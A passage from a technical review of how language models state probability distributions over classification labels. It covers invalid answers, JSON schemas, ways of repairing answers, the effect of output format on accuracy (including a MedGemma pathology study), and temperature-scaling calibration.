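|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 3 | 3,581 | 6 (Claude Sonnet 5: 2 answers, Qwen3-32B: 4) |
| Online comments | 3 | 3,000 | 26 (all Qwen3-32B) |
| Protest reports | 4 | 4,308 | 37 (all models together) |

GPT-5.6 Luna had no invalid answers on the first two datasets. The exclusions cover every kind of invalid answer, so answers that didn't sum to one were no more common than the exclusions. All three models ran at a sampling temperature of 1, which evidently does little harm with so few labels.

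Differences in prompts and label sets probably explain part of the improvement since 2024, along with better models. Wang and Li's prompt includes the instruction that the values "must sum to 1", which the 2024 prompt lacked. Their label sets were also tiny. There seems to be no comparable test from 2026 with dozens of labels, so it is unclear how often a current model's probabilities would sum to one for sixty intents.

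The closest experiment is in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which gave models a person's demographic details and asked for the probability of each answer that person might choose. Questions had two to four options in a US survey and three to ten in the World Values Survey.

| Model | Invalid answers, US survey | Invalid answers, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
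| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | near zero | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |

These failures were replies from which the researchers' program couldn't extract a usable list. The program didn't reject lists for having the wrong total, because it renormalised any list with a positive total. The limit of 100 tokens per reply may have caused some of the failures, since ten options written on separate lines can easily exceed it.

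Haiku's failures seem to have been concentrated on the longer scales. The researchers also tested a simple lookup table that predicts a person's answers from those of demographically similar people. It was off by an average of 2.02 scale points across all the World Values Survey cases, but by 1.67 points on the cases where Haiku gave a valid answer. The token limit is a poor explanation for Llama 3.1 8B's failures on more than half of the US questions, because each required at most four numbers.

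Small models had similar trouble in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.2 1B always gave a usable reply when asked to pick one survey answer, but never when asked for a percentage for every answer. The 11B version gave a usable distribution for 32% to 71% of questions, depending on the survey, and the 90B version always did. When the prompt told the model to imagine being a member of a demographic group, the 11B version's rate fell to between 4% and 27%, partly because it refused to play the role.

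### Ways to break the label set

The 2024 success rate tests only the total, and an answer can have the right total with the wrong labels. It can go wrong in several ways:

- **A missing label.** An answer that names three of the sixty intents, with 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0, sums to one and passes.
- **An invented label.** "Positive 0.6, neutral 0.2, mixed 0.2" also passes, although "mixed" isn't allowed and "negative" is missing.
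- **A misspelt label.** The model may write "Positive" for "positive", or "audio_volume_lower" for "audio_volume_down".
- **A duplicated label.** Suppose the model writes positive 0.6, neutral 0.1, negative 0.2 and then positive 0.1. The written total is 1.0. Common parsers silently keep only the last value for a repeated name, which leaves positive at 0.1 and a total of 0.4.

Misspellings are the easiest to repair automatically. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, Cory and Küpper (2026) used language models to mark personal data in network traffic, a task with a fixed list of labels but no stated probabilities. When a model writes a label that isn't on the list, their program compares that label's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) with those of the valid labels and substitutes the closest one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it discards the annotation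 or flags it for another attempt.

This works well for slips like "Date of Birth" in place of "Date of birth". It is riskier for the sixty intents, because "iot_hue_lighton" and "iot_hue_lightup" are both valid, as are "email_query" and "email_querycontact", and a garbled version of one could be replaced with the other. The substitute may also be a label that already has a number in the same answer, so someone has to decide whether to add the two numbers.

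Kambhatla and colleagues asked for a list of percentages in a fixed order, without label names, which means the model can't misspell a label. But if it returns four numbers for five choices, there is no way to tell which is missing, and if it swaps two numbers, the answer still looks valid.

### What a JSON schema can enforce

Many services let the user attach a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the reply's format. For the restaurant review, a schema can require the keys "positive", "neutral" and "negative", forbid any others, and require each value to be a number. It can also limit each number to between 0 and 1, although services differ in which schema rules they enforce. As the model writes, a strict service blocks any token that would break the format, so a completed reply cannot have missing, invented or misspelt labels.

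A schema can't make the probabilities sum to one, because the standard schema language can restrict each number separately but not their sum. An answer that gives 0.9 to each of three labels would satisfy the schema.

Wang and Li used a strict schema for Luna. For Qwen, they used a weaker setting that asks for a JSON object without fixing its keys. Luna gave no invalid answers on the news sentences and online comments, while Qwen gave 30. The schema may have helped, but the comparison can't show how much because the models also differ. A schema can't make probabilities sum to one, so Luna's correct totals must have come from the model itself.

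Someone running an open model could enforce the total by calculating the last number as one minus the sum of the others. This would put all the error on the last label. If the model had already written 0.7 and 0.4, the last label would get −0.1.

Cory and Küpper still check the labels with a schema in place. This is worthwhile because a reply can stop partway when it reaches the token limit. That is a real risk with sixty intents, whose names and numbers take several hundred tokens to write out.

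### Repairing a bad answer

Suppose a model gives the review "Good food, slow service" probabilities of 0.6 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.3 for mixed. The probabilities sum to 1.1, "mixed" isn't in the label set, and "negative" is missing.

| Repair | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Other | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the answer | – | – | – | – | Failures are unrelated to the text |
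| Ask again | new | new | new | – | A later valid answer is as good as a valid first one |
| Drop "mixed", set "negative" to zero, renormalise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | – | The 0.3 on "mixed" says nothing about the other labels |
| Count "mixed" as "neutral", set "negative" to zero, renormalise | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | – | "Mixed" and "neutral" mean the same |
| Drop "mixed", set "negative" to zero, keep the shortfall as "other" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | The right label may be outside the label set |

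The probability of "neutral" ranges from 0.20 to 0.45 depending on the repair. In this example, the treatment of "mixed" affects this probability far more than the 0.1 excess in the total.

Asking the model again is reasonable if the failure was a random error. But asking again may favour extreme answers, because a model that gave 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35, which sum to 1.10, is more likely to get the total right with 1, 0 and 0.

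Renormalising keeps the ratios between the labels' probabilities, so the top label stays the same. It recovers the intended distribution only if every number is off by the same factor, as when the model writes 70, 20 and 10 instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If only one number is wrong, renormalising spreads the error to the others. For example, if the model wrote 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 but the first number should have been 0.6, renormalising gives 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09.

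Filling in zeros for missing labels and then renormalising can change an answer drastically, and the program that Zihan Chen and colleagues used does both. If a reply named only one option and gave it 0.3, the program would raise that to 1. An answer with zero for every label can't be renormalised, and the program counts it as invalid.

Setting a missing label to zero treats an omission as a claim that the label is impossible, which causes the problem with log loss described earlier. Cheng Wang and colleagues add 10⁻⁹ in their code before taking logarithms. With that addition, a zero on the correct label gives a log loss of 20.7, so one such case in a hundred raises the average by 0.21. Filling in zeros is much easier to justify if the prompt includes a rule that any omitted label counts as zero. With sixty intents, the rule would also make the replies far shorter.

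Keeping the shortfall as "other" only works when the allowed labels total less than one. The "None of the above" option described earlier, which Li and colleagues also required in their mathematics prompt, gives this leftover probability a place from the start. If the label set is complete, "other" is never correct, but including it can improve or worsen the score, depending on the true label. If the review is positive, the answer with "other" has a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.125 for 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the review is neutral, the answer with "other" scores slightly better, at 1.04 against 1.125.

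### How excluding failures changes the score

Rejecting invalid answers is the simplest rule, but it gives a fair score only if the failures are unrelated to how hard the texts are, and several results suggest they are related.

On the voice commands, Cheng Wang and colleagues also compared the three models on only the 2,929 texts for which all three had a usable answer. Mixtral had failed on most of the texts this removed. Removing 44 of Claude 3's texts raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 79.7%, so it must have got only about 20 of those 44 right. The commands that led Mixtral to write unusable replies were evidently harder for Claude 3 as well.

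Wang and Li's exclusions were uneven too. They compared the amount of hate speech on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using equal numbers of comments from each. Of the 26 comments they excluded because Qwen's answers were invalid, 15 came from Reddit, 11 from Twitter and none from YouTube. If failures were equally likely on every platform, the chance of none coming from YouTube would be about 1 in 40,000. Losing 26 of 3,000 comments can hardly have affected their results, but a higher failure rate with the same pattern could have distorted the comparison between platforms.

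In the survey experiment, Zihan Chen and colleagues calculated accuracy first on valid answers alone and then with every invalid answer counted as wrong. Invalid answers were common enough to change the results completely.

| Model and survey | Invalid answers | Accuracy on valid answers | Accuracy with invalid answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, US survey | 57% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
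| Llama 3.1 8B, World Values Survey | 85% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, World Values Survey | 40% | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The last column is the fairer measure for a system that must label every text automatically. A company that sends failed answers to human readers could use the accuracy on valid answers, as long as it counts the failures as part of the readers' workload.

Scores for probabilities need a different convention, because an invalid answer contains no distribution to score. One reasonable choice is to replace the invalid answer with equal probabilities for all labels. It then gets no credit, but it also avoids the much larger penalty for a confident wrong answer.

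## Does asking for a distribution change the predicted label?

Much work on stated probabilities assumes that asking for them doesn't change the predicted label. Suppose a company knows that its prompt labels 94% of reviews correctly. It might start asking for a probability for every label, take the most probable label, and assume that this label is still right 94% of the time.

A language model may predict a different label when asked for a distribution, because what it writes first affects what it writes next. A model asked only for a label chooses one immediately, whereas a model asked to fill in "negative", "neutral" and "positive" in that order must write a number for "negative" before it has written anything about the other two. Someone then has to compare the finished numbers to find its predicted label. Wang and Li's comparison of distributions with top labels, described earlier,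 doesn't test whether the label changes, because both came from the same answer.

Two results support the view that asking for a distribution doesn't change the predicted label. Ante Wang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when they asked for distributions on multiple-choice and factual questions. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Dropping the request for a confidence score left accuracy unchanged after a correction for chance. But Wang's group let the models reason before writing any numbers, and Zhang's group asked for only one number rather than a full distribution.

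### A prompt that cost 14 percentage points

The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from image classification. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) tested MedGemma-27b, a medical model that reads both images and text, on sorting small patches of bowel tissue into nine types. The test used 10,004 validation patches and 7,180 patches from another clinical centre. In the main comparison, the prompts had the same introduction and tissue descriptions, but one asked for the three most likely types with probabilities and the other asked for a probability for all nine.

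| | Validation | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, top three | 38.2% | 42.2% |
| Accuracy, all nine | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| Loss on patches where both answers were usable | 14.8 points | 13.4 points |
| Loss with unusable answers counted as errors | 17.3 points | 16.9 points |

Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy. The top-three prompt hurt accuracy little by comparison. On the validation patches, it was 2.6 points less accurate than a prompt asking for one label and one confidence, but at the other centre it was 6.9 points more accurate.

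The two prompts differed in their final instructions as well as in the number of probabilities requested, so the number alone may not explain the results. The top-three prompt ended with an instruction to use exactly the given format. The nine-type prompt ended with an instruction not to add "commentary, reasoning, a chosen answer" or any other text around the nine lines. Sinhal and colleagues therefore wrote a third prompt for all nine probabilities without this prohibition. They tested it on 1,800 patches from each centre, 200 per tissue type. The table shows the validation results, with accuracy calculated on usable answers.

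| Prompt | Token limit | Usable answers | Accuracy | Average tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 256 | 99% | 38.7% | 37 |
| All nine, with prohibition | 256 | 93% | 18.3% | 86 |
| All nine, with prohibition | 1,024 | 93% | 17.8% | 86 |
| All nine, no prohibition | 1,024 | 86% | 38.2% | 480 |

On patches where both nine-type prompts gave usable answers, removing the prohibition raised accuracy by 18.8 points at one centre and 19.1 at the other. When neither prompt had the prohibition, asking for nine types instead of three had no detectable effect on accuracy, with an uncertainty range on the validation patches from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.0. However, asking for nine produced more unusable answers, and if these count as errors, the top-three prompt was about five points more accurate at both centres.

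With the prohibition, MedGemma put 81% of its usable validation predictions in a single tissue type and never predicted two of the nine types. Without the prohibition, the most frequently predicted type got 21%.

The number of types may still matter. Without the prohibition, the model usually discussed each tissue type in prose before giving its nine numbers, whereas it answered the top-three prompt immediately. That reasoning may have made up for some harm from the longer list. About one reply in ten fit within the original limit of 256 tokens, and on those patches accuracy was not clearly different from the top-three prompt's. But there were only 179 and 232 such patches, and they may not be typical, since the model happened to answer them briefly.

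The third prompt removed the whole prohibition, so it is also unclear which part matters. The longer replies suggest that reasoning helped, but the top-three prompt did just as well without visible reasoning, perhaps because its first line is a chosen answer. Sinhal and colleagues suggest next testing a prompt that allows reasoning but still forbids a chosen answer, which would help separate the two explanations.

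The descriptions of the tissue types mattered about as much as the output format. A top-three prompt without them got only 20.8% of the validation patches right, down from 38.7%, though this prompt also forbade commentary and reasoning, which may explain part of the drop. The sixty-intent prompt described earlier may have the same problem, because it gives the model only the intents' names.

### Nine zeros and a blank image

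With the prohibition, 7.6% of answers on the validation patches and 7.7% at the other centre were unusable. In nearly all of these (94.0% and 98.6%), the model listed all nine tissue types correctly but gave each a probability of zero, which renormalising can't fix.

These failures were most common for fat and empty background, the two types with the least visible texture. On the validation patches, 46% of answers for fat and 17% for background were unusable. The model seemed to treat these patches as if they showed nothing, so Sinhal and colleagues replaced them with a plain grey image.

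| Prompt | Answers to a plain grey image |
|---|---|
| Top three | Nearly always background 0.70, fat 0.20, debris 0.10 |
| All nine, with prohibition | Nine zeros every time |
| All nine, no prohibition | Never nine zeros, 80% usable |

The top-three answer is a sensible guess about an empty slide. The "every time" in the second row covers 1,800 identical requests at a sampling temperature of zero, so it amounts to one answer repeated. With random visual noise instead, the prompt with the prohibition produced a usable, confident distribution 99.9% of the time. A lack of information therefore doesn't explain the zeros, which appear when the image has no features and the prompt also forbids the model from giving a chosen answer or reasoning.

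As with the exclusions described earlier, dropping the answers with nine zeros would have distorted the test by removing many of the fat patches but few of the cancer patches.

### Three other models

Sinhal and colleagues tested three other models on the top-three prompt and the nine-type prompt with the prohibition. In the table, unusable answers count as errors.

| Model | Top three, validation | All nine, validation | Loss, validation | Loss, other centre |
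|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.2% | 30.0% | 4.2 points | 5.3 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 38.3% | 16.9% | 21.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 39.4% | 35.6% | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.3% | 54.5% | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |

All four models lost accuracy, but only MedGemma's accuracy collapsed. The other three lost two to five points, which is probably a better guide to how an ordinary model would respond to such a prompt. Even that loss would cancel the benefit of slightly better calibration in many applications. The researchers didn't run the third prompt on these models, so the smaller losses could come from the prohibition, the longer list or both.

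MedGemma is built on Gemma 3 and is the only one of the four models with extra medical training. That training is an obvious possible cause, but this can't be checked with only one medical model.

The study has other limits. All requests went through one university's service, so a fault in how that service ran MedGemma could have contributed to the nine zeros. None of the models reasoned before replying, and the researchers excluded a fifth model because its hidden reasoning used up the 256-token limit before it wrote an answer. The task was also hard for all of these models, whereas current models perform well on many text classification tasks.

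### Which signal to use for deferral

The researchers also tested which signal best identifies the answers that a human should check. They measured the area under a curve like the accuracy-rejection curve described earlier, and subtracted the area that a random order would give.

| Signal | Validation | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.182 | 0.178 |
| Entropy of the stated top three | 0.049 | 0.134 |
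| Entropy of the nine stated probabilities, with prohibition | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. For the first row, the researchers computed it over the model's five most probable tokens at the start of its answer. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest when all five are equally likely.

The study detected no advantage of the nine stated probabilities over a random order, except from sending the unusable answers to a human first. The stated top three were useful and worked better than a single stated confidence at both centres. On the validation patches, the single confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

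First-token entropy was the best signal at both centres. It took 9,223 distinct values on the validation patches, compared with 16 for the stated top three, but reducing it to 16 levels made no measurable difference. Token probabilities therefore ordered the answers better even at the same resolution, which is stronger evidence in their favour than the number of distinct values. This evidence is limited to images and comes mostly from one unusual model.

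### Output formats in text experiments

Most text experiments on output formats vary the format of a single answer rather than ask for a list of probabilities. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for JSON with one field for its reasoning and one for its answer cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 77% to 49%.

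Classification accuracy mostly held steady or improved when models had to answer in a fixed format. In the task with the most labels, choosing a patient's disease from 49 options, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 42% right in free text, 60% when asked for JSON, and 85% in a mode that enforced valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 44% in free text to 56% when asked for JSON and 52% in the enforced mode. The researchers suggest that a fixed format reduces errors in selecting an answer. One exception was LLaMA 3 8B on a task about stereotypes, where accuracy fell from 65% to 39% when the model was asked for JSON but reached 75% in the enforced mode.

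One failure resembles the effect of MedGemma's prohibition. In the enforced JSON mode, when GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words, it always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help. Its accuracy was 2%, compared with 57% in free text.

Studies disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. For six open models on the first three tasks, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open models on school mathematics with hidden reasoning turned off. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly, while enforcing it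 lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. This range suggests that the answer depends on the model, so someone who uses a strict JSON schema should measure accuracy with the schema switched on.

Newer commercial models seem much less affected. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did about as well or slightly better when asked for a structured reply. Enforcing an unfamiliar format could still reduce accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the service enforced XML, often because it wrote a placeholder instead of the answer, but it did not have this problem with JSON.

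Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, attributes the differences between models to spare capacity. On this account, a model that can solve a task easily can also handle a complicated format, but a model near its limit can't do both at once. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 89.3% right in free text and 88.7% with a long JSON schema. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% in free text to 34.3% with the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because it ran out of tokens, and a higher token limit raised its schema score to 84.0%.

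The result for Sonnet is less reliable than it looks. When Fan later repeated a test of the long schema, Sonnet got only 60% and 63% right instead of 93%, while its results with other formats stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in the service. If so, a prompt that did not reduce accuracy when tested may do so later.

MedGemma and Mistral Small had nearly the same accuracy with the top-three prompt, yet MedGemma lost five to seven times as much of it. Spare capacity may explain part of the loss from a complicated schema, but it doesn't explain this difference. If it were the whole explanation, models with similar accuracy should lose similar amounts.

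Fan's test of a very short schema, a JSON object containing only the final answer, is closer to the question here.

| Model | Free text | Only the answer | One reasoning field, then the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% |

GPT-4o did very badly when the output format left no room for reasoning, and recovered fully when the format allowed it. The other three models were mostly fine either way. As in the pathology results, a bare output format can badly hurt one model and barely affect another with similar abilities. Sentiment and topic labels depend far less on written working than competition mathematics does, so the loss for ordinary text classification is probably smaller, though none of these experiments measured it.

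### Decimal places and label order

Cheng Wang and colleagues found that an even smaller change to the prompt can reverse a label. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet for film-review probabilities to one decimal place and then to two. For two reviews, the probability of "positive" fell from 0.9 to 0.15. The change made the label wrong for a review that praised *Boogie Nights* while complaining that the Academy had ignored it, but corrected the label for a review that mocked the special effects in a film about Hercules with what looked like praise.

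Changes this large were rare. For more than 95% of reviews, the two probabilities differed by less than 0.2. But more labels than the two examples must have changed, because the second decimal raised accuracy by 0.4 points on a test set of almost 25,000 reviews, a net gain of about a hundred correct labels. Some of these reviews may have been tied at 0.5 before the second decimal broke the tie.

They also gave Claude 3 Sonnet the six emotions in five orders: the original, its reverse and three random ones. Accuracy averaged 0.542 ± 0.004, and they describe the differences as modest. However, the paper calls the 0.004 a variance. If that is correct, the standard deviation is about six percentage points, which isn't modest.

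The paper's log losses fit the literal reading better. Log loss was 2.30 with the original label order and averaged 2.58 ± 0.05 over the five orders. None of five values can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so if the original run is one of the five, 0.05 can't be a standard deviation. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that label order is harmless than it first appears.

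Two prompts can have the same accuracy and still predict different labels, since each can get 54% right on different texts. Labels can also change under the same prompt. When Sinhal and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 for the top-three prompt, 23% of MedGemma's predicted labels changed. A count of how many labels a new prompt changes should therefore be compared with how many change when the old prompt is repeated.

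### The instruction "give only the probabilities"

People tell models to return only the numbers so that a program can easily read the reply. Cheng Wang and colleagues included this instruction in their prompt, and it is close to the prohibition given to MedGemma. They didn't publish the same models' accuracy when asked for only a label, so we can't tell whether Claude 3 got just 54% of the emotions right because the task was hard or partly because of the instruction. On film reviews it got 94% right, so the instruction could have lowered its accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.

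The risk is probably lower with a model that reasons before it replies, because the instruction restricts only the visible answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, turning on hidden reasoning removed most of the loss from structured formats on mathematics and science questions. The risk seems highest for small or specialised models, for models with reasoning turned off, and for tasks that require some reasoning.

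A safer prompt can still produce a machine-readable reply, such as a JSON object with a short reasoning field first, then the chosen label, then the probabilities. The order of the fields matters, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's last-letter failure shows. If the chosen label doesn't have the highest probability, a program can flag the text for a human. Another method is to let the model answer freely, then ask for the structured version in a second call. In Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons with a single structured reply, this method improved accuracy significantly in 42 and worsened it significantly in two.

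Both methods take more compute. MedGemma used more than five times as many tokens when it was allowed to reason freely. Sinhal and colleagues recommend asking for a ranked top three instead, which took little compute and was just as accurate, but doesn't divide the remaining probability among the other labels. A top three is enough for deciding which cases a human should check, but not for someone who needs a probability for each of the sixty intents.

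Whichever prompt a user prefers, a few hundred labelled texts are enough to detect a large loss. The user runs a label-only prompt and the distribution prompt on the same texts and counts those that only one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 500 texts, only the label prompt is right on 30 and only the distribution prompt is right on 12. The distribution prompt is then 18 texts, or 3.6 percentage points, worse. McNemar's test checks whether such a gap could easily be chance:

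$$\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = 7.7$$

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two prompts were equally accurate, so this loss is probably real.

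## How calibration varies across models and datasets, and what rescaling does

A prompt can produce badly calibrated probabilities without reducing accuracy. The calibration error varies with the model and the dataset, and a user with some labelled texts can correct part of it by rescaling the probabilities. For stated distributions, the main evidence on both points is still an experiment from October 2024.

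### Three models on three datasets

Cheng Wang and colleagues rescaled the distributions that their three models had written for the film reviews (the IMDB dataset), emotion texts (Emotion) and voice commands (MASSIVE) described earlier. They used a temperature t, fitted on separate labelled texts. A t above 1 flattens a distribution and a t below 1 sharpens it. The table gives ECE in percentage points, so 3.7 means 0.037.

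| Dataset (labels) | Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | t | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2) | Claude 2 | 93.5% | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (2) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.2% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| IMDB (2) | Mixtral | 93.2% | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Emotion (6) | Claude 2 | 54.9% | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
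| Emotion (6) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.0% | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 2.11 | 2.30 |
| Emotion (6) | Mixtral | 51.4% | 16.9 | 4.9 | 1.75 | 2.64 | 1.98 |
| MASSIVE (60) | Claude 2 | 73.6% | 14.5 | 7.2 | 1.53 | 3.21 | 2.30 |
| MASSIVE (60) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.2% | 11.1 | 7.8 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 1.81 |
| MASSIVE (60) | Mixtral | 68.9% | 15.3 | 10.0 | 1.65 | 3.37 | 2.46 |

Rescaling lowered ECE in all nine cases and left accuracy unchanged. Claude 3's rescaling temperature of 0.64 on the film reviews means it was underconfident there, which fits the earlier worry that asking for distributions makes models too cautious on easy tasks. Repeating the experiment at a sampling temperature of 1 changed ECE before rescaling by at most 2.8 points.

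ECE was lowest with two labels and mostly highest with sixty, but three datasets are too few to show that the number of labels is the cause. Difficulty doesn't explain the order, because both Claude models were worse calibrated on the voice commands than on the emotions, which were the hardest task for every model. The Claude models seem to have been less confident on the emotions and to have given probabilities close to 1 for the commands.

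Saravia and colleagues, who published the Emotion dataset in 2018, collected tweets with emotion hashtags and used the hashtags as labels. The writer's hashtag may differ from the emotion a reader would infer from the words, so a model can read a message sensibly, give a confident answer and still be marked wrong.

Results from newer models support this reading. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models on a sample of the same dataset. Claude Opus 5 did best of the 19, with 62% of its answers correct and a macro-F1 of 0.62. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight. An open model with two billion parameters, decider-2b, which was built to choose among options, had a macro-F1 of 0.81. Such a small model is unlikely to understand emotions better than Opus 5, so it had probably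 learned this dataset's conventions, perhaps by training on similar data. Some of the apparent overconfidence on Emotion may therefore be disagreement about what the labels mean.

### Temperature scaling and the second softmax

Guo and colleagues, who popularised temperature scaling for modern neural networks, applied it to the logits:

$$p_k(t) = \frac{\exp(z_k/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/t)}$$

The user tries different values of t on labelled texts and keeps the one with the lowest log loss or ECE. Adjusting t never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes this as a defining property of the method.

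A chat model that writes probabilities provides no logits. Using the written probabilities as logits applies the second softmax described earlier for token readouts. If a model writes 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the exponentials are 1 and 2.72, so at t = 1 a completely certain answer becomes 0.27 and 0.73.

The remedy is to take logarithms first. Suppose the probabilities did come from a softmax whose exponentials had the total S. Then

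$$\ln p_k = z_k - \ln S$$

The logarithms equal the logits apart from a constant, and a constant subtracted from every logit cancels in the softmax. So the logarithms can stand in for the logits:

$$p_k(t) = \frac{\exp\bigl((\ln p_k)/t\bigr)}{\sum_{j}\exp\bigl((\ln p_j)/t\bigr)} = \frac{p_k^{1/t}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/t}}$$

At t = 1 this is plain renormalising, so the formula also repairs lists that don't sum to one.

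If a model writes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a review, the formula with t = 2 takes their square roots (0.837, 0.447 and 0.316) and divides each by their total, 1.600. With t = 0.5, it squares the probabilities instead.

| Method | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Logarithms, t = 2 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 |
| Logarithms, t = 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
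| Direct scaling, t = 1 | 0.464 | 0.281 | 0.255 |
| Direct scaling, t = 0.355 | 0.700 | 0.171 | 0.129 |

The last row shows that direct scaling can't recover the original answer. Even with a t that brings "positive" back to 0.7, the probabilities of the other two labels end up closer together than in the model's answer. This happens because direct scaling uses the differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic method uses their ratios. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 is tiny, so direct scaling barely separates them, even though their ratio is a hundred to one.

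Even with the logarithmic formula, no single temperature is guaranteed to correct a chat model's written probabilities, because they don't come from a softmax over the labels. They are also rounded, and *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide that uses the same formula, warns that a temperature fitted on rounded probabilities only approximates one fitted on logits.

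Rescaling can also change which texts look most certain. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out that two answers with the same top probability can have different top probabilities after rescaling, because the denominator depends on the whole distribution. At t = 2, the top probability falls to 0.55 for an answer of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but to 0.46 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A company that has people read the texts with the least confident answers may therefore send them different texts after rescaling.

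### The wrong method often scored better

In an appendix, Cheng Wang and colleagues compare the two methods on the texts for which all three models produced usable answers. The results fit poorly with the paper's main argument.

| Dataset | Model | ECE, logarithms | ECE, direct | Log loss, logarithms | Log loss, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Claude 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| IMDB | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
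| IMDB | Mixtral | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Emotion | Claude 2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Emotion | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.24 | 1.32 |
| Emotion | Mixtral | 5.0 | 8.8 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| MASSIVE | Claude 2 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.29 | 1.54 |
| MASSIVE | Claude 3 Sonnet | 7.3 | 2.2 | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| MASSIVE | Mixtral | 10.0 | 6.5 | 2.46 | 1.74 |

Direct scaling had the lower log loss in every row, though by only 0.009 for Claude 3 on the film reviews. It also had the lower average ECE for Claude 2 (3.3 against 4.5) and Claude 3 (2.6 against 4.1), but a slightly higher one for Mixtral (5.9 against 5.6).

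The paper replies that direct scaling is not a correct calibration procedure, because it flattens the distribution and then needs a very small temperature, between 0.16 and 0.37, to reverse the flattening. It adds that temperatures below 1 contradict the usual finding that models are overconfident. This reply is not very convincing, because the two temperatures are on different scales. In direct scaling, two labels can differ by at most 1, so no label can get a high probability unless the temperature is small.

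A better explanation may be that models give some classes a probability of zero. The paper doesn't test this, and the calculations below are not from it, but they use its fitted temperatures and, like its code, add 10⁻⁹ to probabilities before taking logarithms.

Suppose Claude 3 gives one of the sixty intents a probability of 1 and the other 59 a probability of 0, and the correct intent is among the 59. With logarithms and t = 1.6, the log loss for this command is

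$$\frac{-\ln(10^{-9})}{1.6} = \frac{20.7}{1.6} \approx 13.0$$

Under direct scaling with t = 0.16, the chosen intent has an exponential of e^(1/0.16), or 518, and each of the others has an exponential of 1. The log loss is

$$\ln(518 + 59) \approx 6.4$$

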